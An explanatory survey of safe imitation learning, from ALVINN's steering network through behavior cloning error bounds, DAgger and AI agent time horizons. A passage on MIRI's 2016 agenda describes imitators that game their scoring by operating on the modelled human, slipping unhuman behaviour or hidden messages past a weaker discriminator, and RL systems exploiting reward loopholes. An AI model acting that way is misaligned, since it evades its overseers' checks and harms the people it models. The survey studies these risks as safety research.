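# Safe imitation learning: open problems and research agendas

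## What is imitation learning, and what would make it safe?

Imitation learning trains an AI system by example. A person, or another system, performs a task while a computer records each situation and the action that followed. The learner then adjusts until it acts in much the same way. Engineers apply the method to robots, self-driving vehicles and language models. The usual reason for choosing it, given in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), is that people can often show how to do a task, such as grasping an object, far more easily than they can write a numerical reward that would produce the same behavior.

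### A network that learned to steer

A well-known early example is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau (1989) trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated road scenes, each paired with the correct steering direction, rather than on a human driver's steering, because collecting enough real images was impractical. The van then followed a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second.

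Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version that learned from a person driving the van at about 4 miles per hour. The network took in a camera image reduced to 30 by 32 pixels, passed it through five intermediate units and produced activity on 30 output units, which represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusted the network's weights to bring its output closer to the person's steering direction. After about 50 rounds, or about five minutes of driving, the network could drive the same road, and stretches it had not been trained on, at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

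The simple version of this scheme had a flaw, which Pomerleau foresaw in 1989. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no examples of returning there after drifting, which the network will sometimes need to do. To create such examples, Pomerleau shifted each image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right in quarter-meter steps, and calculated the corrected steering direction for each shifted view.

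On long straight stretches, the network also began to forget how to take curves. Pomerleau therefore kept a store of 200 road scenes and replaced only 15 in each round. He replaced the ten scenes that the network handled best and five chosen at random, so that the store would not fill up with moments when the driver had briefly steered the wrong way. Much of the later research on safe imitation addresses these same difficulties in larger systems.

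### The basic terms

The driver here is the demonstrator, which much of the literature calls the expert. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a (the steering direction) in each situation s (the camera image). Nobody can write down the driver's own policy, π*, and the learner sees only the actions it produces. The horizon, H, is the number of consecutive decisions in a task. A half-mile drive at full speed lasts 90 seconds, and ALVINN could process 25 images per second, so the horizon is about 2,250.

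Behavior cloning is the plainest form of imitation learning. It treats the recordings as a prediction exercise: given the situation, predict what the demonstrator did next. A loss function measures how wrong the prediction was, and training makes the loss smaller. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets out the two common choices. Where the action is a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted angle and the driver's. Where the learner picks from a list of separate actions, the usual choice is the logarithmic loss. With n recorded runs, the learner looks for the policy

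$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \sum_{\text{all recorded pairs } (s,\, a)} \log \frac{1}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

The loss adds up a penalty for every decision in every run, based on how much probability the policy gave to the demonstrator's action. A policy that gave the driver's choice a probability of 0.9 gets a penalty of about 0.1, while one that gave it 0.01 gets 4.6. The loss therefore penalizes a policy most when it gives almost no probability to something the demonstrator did. ALVINN's training target was between these two choices. It was a smooth hill of activity across neighboring output units, centered on the driver's direction, and Pomerleau compared it to a probability distribution over steering directions.

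In the formula, Π is the policy class, the set of all policies the learner can represent. For ALVINN, it contains every steering rule that some setting of the network's weights would produce. Realizability is the strong assumption that the demonstrator's policy is in this class. A human driver senses more than a 960-pixel camera captures, and *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives this kind of mismatch as a typical way for realizability to fail in robotics. For language, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model of limited size that has to represent all the text on the internet. The most favorable results on how copying errors grow depend on realizability.

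### Copying actions, inferring goals and maximizing rewards

Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces recordings with a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. Training makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward. To train ALVINN this way, an engineer would have to score its driving, perhaps by the distance it covered without leaving the road. Unlike imitation learning, RL would also require exploration, so ALVINN would have to try out steering commands, including bad ones.

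Imitation learning also spares the engineer from having to state the reward, a step that causes much of the safety concern about RL. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a system that plays video games for points. If the system finds a glitch that yields very high scores, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the parts of the game that its programmers cared about. More capable systems are better at finding such loopholes.

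RL can train a model on tasks that people can judge but can't demonstrate. Imitation is limited to what people can demonstrate, as *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, points out. For example, a passenger who can't drive can't provide a demonstration, but can still provide a reward by telling a smooth ride from a rough one.

Inverse reinforcement learning combines elements of both. It infers from the recordings a reward that the demonstrator seems to be pursuing, then trains a policy to pursue that reward. From the driver's recordings, it might infer a preference for the middle of the lane. A policy trained on that preference can work out a way back if the van ends up three meters off the road, where a network that has only copied steering would have no example to copy.

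Taylor and colleagues credit the method with human-level control of an autonomous helicopter, but they doubt that it scales safely. The method assumes that demonstrators are optimizing a reward, and people are often irrational, ill-informed, incompetent or immoral. A system that interprets a driver's mistake as a preference will repeat it. Once the system has a reward to maximize, even an inferred one, it can again exploit loopholes in that reward.

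### Language models as imitators

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Rohatgi and colleagues explain why training it to predict the next token is behavior cloning. The situation is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and the action's only effect is to add that token to the text. The horizon is the length of the text. With these substitutions, the standard training objective for language models is the formula above.

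Pretraining, the first and largest stage, applies that objective to an enormous body of text. The demonstrators are the people who wrote the text, so the model learns to imitate a mixture of many authors. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then applies the same objective to a much smaller, higher-quality data set, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains. According to *What Broke & Why*, a few thousand examples are enough for a model's output to take on their format and phrasing.

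Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the version that *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) describes, the student learns to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than a recording of someone's writing, which shows only the token the writer chose. The student can train on a fixed set of texts or on texts it has generated itself. The second method, called on-policy distillation, is like asking the driver what to do in places where the network has steered the van.

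| Setting | Demonstrator | Situation | What the learner copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALVINN | Human driver | Camera image | Steering direction |
| Pretraining | Authors of the training text | Text so far | Next token |
| SFT | Writers of the example responses, human or machine | Prompt and response so far | Next token |
| Distillation | Teacher model | Prompt and response so far | Next token, or the probabilities of all next tokens |

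The demonstrator in the last row does not have to behave like a person. Sriraman and colleagues note that one of the main successes of on-policy distillation is training a student on a teacher that has gone through RL. The student then imitates behavior that the teacher learned from a reward, so safety arguments that assume a human demonstrator no longer apply directly.

### Two meanings of "safe"

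Researchers who call imitation safe may have either of two standards in mind. One is reliability: the copy does about as well as the demonstrator. Learning theorists measure it by regret,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi})$$

where J is the total reward that a policy earns on average. The learner never observes this reward, and Foster and colleagues stress that the demonstrator does not have to be optimal. The other standard is alignment: the copy does nothing catastrophic that the demonstrator would not have done.

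A system can meet one standard without meeting the other. Suppose each trip earns 1 if the van arrives and 0 if it does not. A network with a regret of 0.001 fails on one more trip in a thousand than the driver would, and the regret is the same whether the van stops on the verge or hits a pedestrian. On the other hand, a network that brakes for every shadow has a large regret but may never hurt anyone. Both standards also take the demonstrator as given, so a perfect copy of a drunk driver would meet both.

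The standards do meet if the copy is close enough. Rohatgi and colleagues use an inequality that holds for any score between 0 and 1 given to a whole run. Let the score be 1 for a run without a catastrophe and 0 for a run with one. The inequality then becomes

$$P(\text{catastrophe under the copy}) \le P(\text{catastrophe under the demonstrator}) + D$$

where D is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart the two policies' distributions over whole runs are. If realizability holds, and the runs in use start from the same mix of situations as the demonstrations, behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss brings D² below 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n. Here |Π| is the number of candidate policies and δ the probability that the bound fails.

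This result is good for ordinary performance, but guarding against catastrophes with it takes a very large number of demonstrations. Even with two candidate policies and 95 percent confidence, the bound guarantees an added risk below one in a million only after about 7.4 trillion demonstrations. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, a sharper bound from Foster and colleagues lowers the figure to about 35 million. These are worst-case calculations, and a real learner may need far fewer demonstrations, but these large numbers explain why people who worry about single disasters have wanted a different kind of guarantee.

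### The research agendas

Researchers in robotics and learning theory have mostly pursued reliability. According to Foster and colleagues, Ross and Bagnell framed the problem in 2010 by analyzing how the loss in performance from copying errors depends on the horizon. In DAgger, a method introduced in 2011, the learner acts and the demonstrator labels the situations it reaches. Researchers have since studied how many demonstrations a learner needs and how much it gains from querying the demonstrator. Foster and colleagues concede that the theory's assumptions are often too coarse to explain the instabilities that engineers see.

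MIRI's 2016 agenda focuses on the alignment standard. Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", and "robust human imitation" was one of their eight research topics. They thought it looked impossibly difficult to write down a fully aligned, general-purpose objective by hand. A system could more modestly consult a person whenever its training data leave the right action unclear. Taylor and colleagues extend this idea by making the person's advice the whole objective, so that the system should "do what a trusted human would have done" given some time to think. They argue that correctly optimizing this objective leads to an outcome no worse than if the trusted human had possessed the system's capabilities. In *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk about the agenda, Taylor says the appeal is that the system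 could use its cognitive advantages while mostly sticking to fairly normal strategies.

Scoring a system on how well it matches what the human "would have done" gives it an incentive to find that out, and some ways of finding out are harmful. In the agenda's example, the system performs brain surgery on the trusted human to get a better prediction. Taylor and colleagues therefore ask for a measurable objective that gives higher scores for better imitation without rewarding such strategies.

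They make the problem concrete with questions and answers. A system A receives a question x in ordinary language and must produce an answer y like one a particular human would give. It has a large collection of earlier pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), from that same human. The problem is to train A with some statistical guarantee that it will eventually give good answers robustly. Working from past answers removes part of the brain-surgery worry, since nothing the system does to the human can change a recorded answer, but it leaves open how to score a new answer.

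One proposal adds a second system, B, to distinguish the answers of the imitator, A, from the human's, and trains A to produce answers that B mistakes for the human's. If B can judge grammar but not content, A will learn to write grammatical nonsense. Taylor asks how much smarter than A B would have to be, because an imitator smarter than B could do very unhuman things too subtly for B to detect. *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, an article on the alignment website Arbital, gives the example of an imitator that produces pictures of cats with hidden messages in them.

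The article compares this with a second approach, in which the imitator assigns probabilities to possible answers and is scored on the probability it gave the human's actual answer. Hidden messages don't improve this score, but the score also doesn't show whether the imitation is bad in absolute terms. If humans always solve a certain Sudoku and the imitator cannot, a distinguishing system can detect the failure by checking the grid, whereas a low probability score might only mean that the human was hard to predict. According to Arbital, such a model also might not be efficient to build, even for behavior that is easy to imitate.

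Language models have largely resolved the practical side of that last point. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so next-token prediction is this second approach at a large scale. We still lack the statistical guarantee requested in the agenda for cases where realizability fails.

Taylor and colleagues also doubted whether imitation would scale to hard tasks, such as designing a new type of jet engine or answering questions in topology. To imitate an expert doing such work, a system might need a detailed psychological model of them, which could be much harder to learn than the engineering itself. Language models have since learned to produce expert-sounding text without anyone building such a model by hand, which weakens the original doubt. *What Broke & Why* raises a narrower one, warning that a model copies the expert's path without learning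 why the path was good, or what to do when no example fits.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a more recent agenda in learning theory. The agenda is part of the Alignment Project, a £27 million funding program. AISI chose its first 60 grantees from more than 800 applications, in fields including learning theory. Applications have since closed, and in *The Alignment Project*, AISI describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely.

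AISI's *Learning Theory* has no separate heading for imitation, but several of the problems it lists apply to imitation learners. Training a system on situations it produces itself reduces the mismatch between training and use, but gives only an average-case bound on regret, so individual errors can still occur. AISI asks whether a system could abstain in risky or uncertain cases while its overseer still learns enough and total regret stays bounded. It also asks for an algorithm whose average regret per decision shrinks toward zero even when the world contains irreversible "traps" and the true environment lies outside everything the learner can represent (non-realizability).

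## How fast do small copying errors grow?

The regret of a copy depends on how often it errs and how much regret each error adds. When a program sorts photographs, a wrong label affects only one photograph, because it doesn't change which photograph comes next. A driving network's errors affect what its camera sees next, so one bad turn of the wheel may lead to a view that the human driver never recorded, where the network is more likely to err again. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that regret can therefore grow with the square of the horizon.

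### The quadratic bound

Suppose that a copy errs with probability ε at each step while it is on the demonstrator's path, that every step off the path costs 1, and that the copy never finds its way back. The first error comes at step t with a probability of at most ε. It costs that step and the H − t steps after it. Adding up over all steps gives an expected loss of at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon\,(H-t+1) \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}$$

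With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the expected loss is about 5 steps. If the copy instead returned to the path immediately, it would lose one step per error, and the expected loss would be εH, or 0.1 steps. The table gives exact values for the same error rate at other horizons.

| Horizon | Steps lost if the copy never recovers | Steps lost if each error costs one step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
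| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 |
| 2,250 | 1,356 | 2.25 |

The loss without recovery grows about ninetyfold between 10 steps and 100. Growth slows once the copy has probably left the path, since it can't lose more steps than the task has. The last row is the half-mile drive at ALVINN's top speed. A network with this error rate and no way to recover would spend 60 percent of the drive off the path.

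*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the bound as εH² and notes that some tasks do produce quadratic growth. It cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts a sequence from its own earlier predictions. In effect, each error flips the learner between right and wrong, so a second error puts it right again. The learner still makes 4.7 mistakes on average when ε is 0.001 and H is 100, because the second error rarely comes soon enough to help.

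The effect of an error thus depends on how well the demonstrator could recover from it. Ross and colleagues let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterward. The extra cost is then at most uεH, where ε must be the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. u is a small constant if a good driver could return to the lane within a few steps, but it is close to H if the wrong action puts the van in a ditch. Even a small u doesn't help a learner trained without examples of recovery, and ordinary demonstrations contain few. DAgger, which the next section covers, collects these missing examples.

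### Why the logarithmic loss does better

The quadratic bound became a standard argument for letting the learner query the demonstrator during training. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that plain behavior cloning can do better than the bound suggests.

Take a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, and let ρ be the probability that the copy departs from the demonstrator's choice at least once during a run. In a run without a departure, the copy loses nothing. In any other run it loses at most R, the largest total reward that a run can earn. Therefore

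$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; R\,\rho$$

The 2010 bound follows from this inequality. A copy that errs with probability ε at each of H steps has a ρ of at most εH. R equals H if every step can earn 1, so the regret is at most εH².

Foster and colleagues improved the estimate of ρ. The logarithmic loss for a run is a sum of logarithms, one for each step, which equals the logarithm of a product. The loss therefore depends only on the probability that the copy gives to the demonstrator's entire sequence of actions, and ρ is how far that probability falls short of 1 on average. With n demonstrations and realizability, ρ is at most a constant times log(|Π|/δ)/n, a bound that does not include the horizon.

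If ρ stays the same while the task gets longer, the error rate per step, ε, has to fall. It can fall because the learner uses the same parameters at every step, so a 1,000-step recording gives the network ten times as many examples as a 100-step one. The old formula, εH², remains correct, but it grows only linearly with H because ε shrinks in proportion to 1/H.

Suppose ρ is 0.01. If the learner can earn a reward of 1 at every step, regret is at most 1 at a horizon of 100 and at most 10 at a horizon of 1,000. If the only reward is 1 for arriving, regret is at most 0.01 at both horizons.

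Avoiding quadratic growth requires sharing parameters across steps. If a learner trained a separate network for each step, each network would have n examples however long the task was, the logarithm of |Π| would grow in proportion to H, and the quadratic growth would return. The choice of loss also matters. Rohatgi and colleagues note that even when realizability holds, the logarithmic loss gives a better dependence on the horizon than the squared loss or a simple count of mismatches.

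Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. They varied the horizon and the number of demonstrations, and put total reward on the same scale at every horizon. Regret did not increase with the horizon in either task. The demonstrators were trained neural networks, which another network can represent far more easily than a person, so the experiments provide little evidence about cases where realizability fails badly.

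People are also less consistent than the theorem's demonstrator. Quadrupling the number of demonstrations cuts the guaranteed limit on regret to a quarter for a deterministic demonstrator, but only to half for one who acts partly at random. This is because one recording reveals a fixed choice, but it takes thousands to tell a driver who turns left half the time from one who turns left 51 percent of the time. The limit still doesn't depend on the horizon if total reward has a fixed ceiling, but a strong guarantee requires many more demonstrations, as the trillions in the previous section's example illustrate.

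### Exponential growth with continuous actions

The argument above relies on counting runs in which the learner reproduces every action exactly. That is possible when the learner picks actions from a list, but practically impossible when the action is a steering angle. A learner may come within a thousandth of a degree of the driver's angle every time and still never match it, in which case ρ is 1 and the bound is useless.

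*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves this for a simple family of functions. A learner can estimate such a function to within about 1/n from n exact samples, but its expected rate of exact matches is zero. Rounding the actions to a finite list makes exact matches possible again but leaves a rounding error at each step.

They then show that these tiny errors can grow exponentially, even in a system that looks forgiving. Their demonstrator and system are both smooth and deterministic. The system is also exponentially stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away at an exponential rate, both when nobody controls the system and when the demonstrator does. One learning algorithm achieves an error of order εₙ on the demonstrator's own path, where εₙ shrinks as the number of demonstrations n grows. For any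 algorithm that returns a "simple" policy, however, some system in the family makes the cost in use at least

$$C \cdot \min\left\{1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

Here C is a constant, and L and M limit how abruptly the learned policy can change from one state to the next. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 at a horizon of 100 and about 17,000 at 200. The second term eventually stops the growth. If we ignore the constants, an error of 0.001 passes 0.1 after about 95 steps.

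The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator keeps its own system steady but would make the other one unstable, and the learner cannot determine from the recordings which system it is in. Both systems settle down without any control, so doing nothing would be safe, but the learner would not be imitating the demonstrator. Any simple policy that fits the recordings well will destabilize one of the two systems, where each small deviation then leads to a larger one.

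When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system, behavior cloning with the squared loss accumulated large errors. Random control inputs did worse at first, but their errors did not accumulate, and they eventually did better than every learned policy tested.

The theorem assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to actions and can't experiment. A policy counts as simple only if its average action changes smoothly with the state, it looks only at the current state, and any randomness it adds is the same in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues show that their construction fails if any one of these restrictions on the policy is dropped. They suggest that this helps explain the success of diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise, and of action chunking, which commits to several actions at once and is covered in the next section.

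Better data can also help. Even simple behavior cloning avoids severe compounding of errors if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. Pomerleau's sideways-shifted road images are an example, because they showed ALVINN places where the driver never went. But if the system is unstable without control, no algorithm that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth in errors, whatever form its policy takes.

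Two of these conditions don't hold when language models write text. The models choose from a finite list of tokens, so exact copying is possible, and the effect of each action is known exactly, because the chosen token is added to the text. The continuous case applies again when a language model controls a robot arm, even if it writes its commands as tokens.

Simchowitz and colleagues built their systems to be hard. The theorem shows only that a designer who has just recordings can't rule out such a system, not how common the bad case is in real robots. In Walker2d, which has continuous actions, regret did not grow with the horizon.

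### Where small errors are costly

The quantity u in the older analysis is a worst case over all situations, and most situations are much better than the worst. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, estimate the cost separately for each state. They freeze a cloned policy and train a second network, the adversary, to make it fail by adding small disturbances to its actions. A third network, the critic, learns to estimate how likely failure is after any given action. The criticality of a state is then

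$$C_\epsilon(s) = \max_{|\delta| \le \epsilon} \bar{Q}(s,\, a^* + \delta) - \bar{Q}(s,\, a^*)$$

where a* is the demonstrator's action, δ is a disturbance no larger than the limit ϵ, and a higher Q̄ means that failure is more likely. A state scores near zero if no permitted disturbance makes much difference to the outcome.

In a simulated task where a robot picks up a hammer and drives in a nail, the score peaks just before the grasp, as the gripper lines up with the handle. A small misalignment at this point makes the hammer fall later, but an error of the same size while the arm is still reaching is easy to correct. Simpler measures, such as the distance to the object or the size of the robot's movement, did not single out the alignment phase.

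Ordinary behavior cloning weights all these moments equally. Ciftci and colleagues found that giving more weight to critical states during training raised the success rate, and that a small selection of demonstrations rich in such states could preserve performance. However, the adversary has to run the policy many times, fail often, and receive a signal of success or failure, so the method needs more than recordings. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) makes the related point that a learner that cannot represent the demonstrator will make some mistakes whatever it does, and has to interact with the environment to find out which of them are serious.

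The score also depends on what counts as failure, which matters for safety. In these experiments, a robot that hit someone's hand and then completed its task would count as a success. A critic trained to detect injuries would probably mark different states as critical.

### Does a constant error rate doom long outputs?

A popular argument extends this concern to language models. If a model has an independent probability e of making a fatal error at each token, an output of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At e = 0.001, an output of 1,000 tokens is correct 37 percent of the time, and an output of 10,000 tokens is correct about once in 22,000 attempts. Rohatgi and colleagues cite the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who suggested in 2023, as others have, that this error growth is a fundamental limit of models that write one token after another.

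The arithmetic is right, but the limit it sets on length depends on the error rate. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) solves the same model of independent steps for the task length a system can manage at a chosen success rate. For a success rate of one half, that length is about 0.69/e, where e is the error rate per step. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes this length ten times greater, so small improvements in accuracy per step can produce large improvements on long tasks.

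The argument also assumes that no error is repaired. A programmer corrects a typing error after seeing the program fail, and a language model that can run its own code can do the same. If a model's 100,000-token outputs succeed half the time, it makes about seven unrepaired, fatal errors per million tokens, plus an unknown number that it fixes along the way.

Under realizability, meaning that the learner can represent the demonstrator exactly, the analysis by Foster and colleagues shows the error per token, e, falling as texts get longer rather than staying constant. Language models cannot exactly represent the people who wrote the internet's text, so we need to know what happens when realizability fails.

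Here Rohatgi and colleagues found that error can again grow with the horizon, H. They compare the trained model with the best model the learner could have chosen. If the best model's squared Hellinger distance from the true distribution is ε², next-token prediction can return a model whose squared distance is about ε²H, capped at a constant. The data contain enough information to avoid this amplification, but the known method for doing so requires a search that takes too much computation to be practical. Rohatgi and colleagues also proved that no training objective that adds up separate losses for each token can avoid a factor of order H in the worst case.

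*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how the amplification arises. Each text is 10,000 tokens long, and each token is either 0 or 1. In one text out of 10,000, which the prompt identifies, every token is 1. In the other texts, the tokens are fair coin flips. The model has one adjustable parameter, θ, between 0 and 1. At θ = 0, it gives 0 and 1 equal probability everywhere, which is correct except on the rare text. At θ = 1, it gives a 1 a probability of 73 percent in the rare text, but it also raises the probability of a 1 in the common texts from 50 to 50.25 percent.

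θ = 0 is clearly better when judged on whole texts, since it goes wrong only once in 10,000 cases. But training with the logarithmic loss picks θ = 1, because the rare text contributes 10,000 separate penalties whenever it appears, and reducing them outweighs a slight loss of accuracy everywhere else. The resulting bias is too small to notice in any single token, but a common text now contains 25 extra 1s on average, half a standard deviation more than it should. Neither more data nor better optimization would help.

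In this example, the model's earlier tokens never cause its later errors, because each token is independent of the others once the prompt is fixed. A training objective can therefore damage long outputs even without the drift that Ross and Bagnell described, and showing the model its own mistakes would not fix the problem.

For models of this kind, with two possible tokens and fixed features, Jiang and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that reduces the amplification from H to at most the order of √H, or from 10,000 to 100 in the example. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, they prove that no efficient algorithm that returns a model from the same class can guarantee less amplification across all such problems. These results show one way errors can grow with length, but they don't measure how much this happens in practice, because they are worst cases for models far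 simpler than a modern language model.

### Models that see their own mistakes

Measurements on language models show that error rates can change during a task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues tested models' ability to carry out a long task separately from their ability to plan it. They gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, and asked them to keep a running total over many turns. They also edited the record of earlier turns to vary the number of wrong answers. The more mistakes the record contained, the more likely a model was to make another. Larger models also showed this effect, but models trained to reason at length before answering largely did not.

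Imitation is a plausible explanation for why a model's mistakes lead to more mistakes. In human writing, a page full of arithmetic errors is more likely to continue with another error than a page without any, so a model that has learned to continue text as people would should reproduce that pattern. If that is the cause, the model is imitating accurately, and the problem is the errors already in the text it is continuing. This would also explain why a model trained further to give correct answers could behave differently.

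Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, found another effect of length in four preregistered experiments with two open reasoning models. The models did the same task at two lengths, and a program could check each step. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. Mistakes in the extra steps are an unlikely cause, since those steps come later. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists that the models had to consult in the prompt.

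Multiplying the success rates of separate steps will therefore tend to overestimate performance on a longer task, even if each rate was measured accurately in a short one. The repaired typing errors above have the opposite effect, and both effects may occur in the same run.

### How long are the tasks that AI agents can complete?

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the net result. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. This horizon is in units of human working time, unlike H, which counts the learner's decisions. In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes.

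Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's data fit a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need for the task. An agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive atom. This is the per-token argument with minutes in place of tokens. A constant risk would put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent horizon at about 19 minutes, compared with the measured 15.

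By 2026 Ord had changed his mind. In a passage that Zhao quotes, he concluded that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life", and that their risk of failure declines as the task goes on. Zhao objects that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot show whether risk declines during a task. If half of all tasks carried a constant risk of 10 percent per minute and the other half a constant risk of 1 percent, the overall risk would appear to fall from about 4.5 percent per minute over the first ten minutes to about 1 percent after an hour, because by then nearly all the surviving runs would be on the lower-risk tasks.

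Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. If the risk per minute were constant within each task, four attempts at a task would carry as much total risk as one attempt at a task four times as long. Requiring all four attempts to succeed should then cut the time horizon to a quarter. But in Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's data, which Zhao cites, the time horizon shrank by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. In Zhao's model, this means that doubling a task's length more than doubles its total risk. The agents might become less reliable as they go on, or longer tasks might be harder from the first minute, as in Zhao's experiments. Results recorded only at the end of a task can't distinguish between these explanations.

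Time horizons have nonetheless grown quickly. Ord notes that by early 2025, the length of the tasks that the best agents could complete was doubling every seven months. METR has since said that the abilities that matter for AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Such growth would have been impossible if the per-token error rate could not be reduced and errors could not be repaired. However, the growth is not a clean test of behavior cloning, because developers also train these models with RL, which rewards them for finishing the task and so for recovering from errors.

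In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in length.

A 50 percent time horizon is also a poor measure of rare failures. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, a model with a 59-minute time horizon would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks up to about 51 seconds long. The type of curve METR fits to its data gives about 38 seconds if it passes through both of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's figures. Both estimates are extrapolations well beyond what the measurements can support, and neither distinguishes harmless failures from catastrophic ones.

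## Does correcting the learner on its own mistakes help?

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, lets the learner make mistakes in order to collect the examples of recovery that ordinary demonstrations lack. After some initial training on demonstrations, it repeats four steps:

1. Run the learner's current policy and record the situations it reaches.
2. Have the demonstrator label each situation with the action they would have taken there.
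3. Add the labeled situations to all the earlier data.
4. Retrain the policy on the enlarged data set.

To train ALVINN this way, a person would ride along while the network steered and give the steering direction they would have chosen for each camera image. If the van drifted a meter to the left, the training data would gain images from that position, paired with turns to the right. Pomerleau's sideways-shifted images served the same purpose, but he had to guess in advance how far the van would stray. DAgger's examples come from the network's actual drift, and they change as the network improves.

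### How recovery limits the damage

Suppose the learner takes action a in situation s, and the demonstrator then takes over for the rest of the task. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected reward from that point on. Foster and colleagues define the recoverability parameter as

$$\mu = \max_{s,\,a}\; \big[\,Q^*(s, \pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s, a)\,\big]$$

This is the quantity u from the older analysis by Ross and colleagues, measured in lost reward.

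To see how μ limits regret, imagine that the demonstrator and the learner share a run. At first the demonstrator takes every step. Then the learner takes step 1 and the demonstrator takes the rest, then the learner takes steps 1 and 2, and so on until the learner takes all H steps. Each change hands the learner one more step. The change costs nothing if the learner chooses the demonstrator's action at that step, and at most μ if it doesn't. If the learner errs at an average rate of ε in the situations it reaches itself, adding up the H changes gives

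$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; \mu\,\varepsilon\,H$$

On ALVINN's 2,250-step drive with ε = 0.001, if a good driver can always undo a wrong turn of the wheel in five steps (μ = 5), the expected loss is at most about 11 steps, compared with 1,356 for a network that never recovers. If μ is close to H, the bound is close to εH² again.

DAgger can keep ε low because it trains on the situations that the learner reaches, which behavior cloning does not.

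### When does interaction beat plain copying?

Behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss also avoids quadratic growth if the demonstrator is deterministic and realizability holds, and it needs no interaction. Foster and colleagues proved that no interactive method can improve on it without further assumptions. For any horizon H and number of runs n, they construct a task with two situations, two actions and two possible demonstrators. A wrong action reduces the total reward by at most 1, so μ is 1. Every method, interactive or not, still has a worst-case expected regret of at least a constant times H/n, which matches the scaling of plain cloning's guarantee.

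Suppose one trip in a thousand is foggy from start to finish, and the driver steers differently in fog. After 1,000 trips, there is a 37 percent chance that none was foggy, whether the driver or the network was steering. The network may then go wrong at every step of its first foggy trip, even though each error alone would be easy to undo. Having the driver label the network's own trips doesn't help, because the network's steering doesn't affect whether a trip is foggy.

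The theorem rules out an improvement that holds for every task and policy class, but interaction can still help a great deal in particular cases. In a two-step task from Foster and colleagues, the demonstrator's first action follows a complicated random pattern that takes many demonstrations to learn, but the second action that corrects a first-step mistake is easy to learn. Behavior cloning has to learn the pattern, while DAgger can get the first step wrong, learn the correction, and match the demonstrator's reward after a handful of runs.

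In another example, the learner can visit a situation where it would find out which of two demonstrators it is copying. The demonstrator never goes there, so recordings don't help. DAgger doesn't go there either, because it only visits situations its current policy leads to. A method that explored deliberately would learn much faster, but it would have to do something no demonstrator had done, which is worrying for safety. Foster and colleagues call both examples somewhat contrived.

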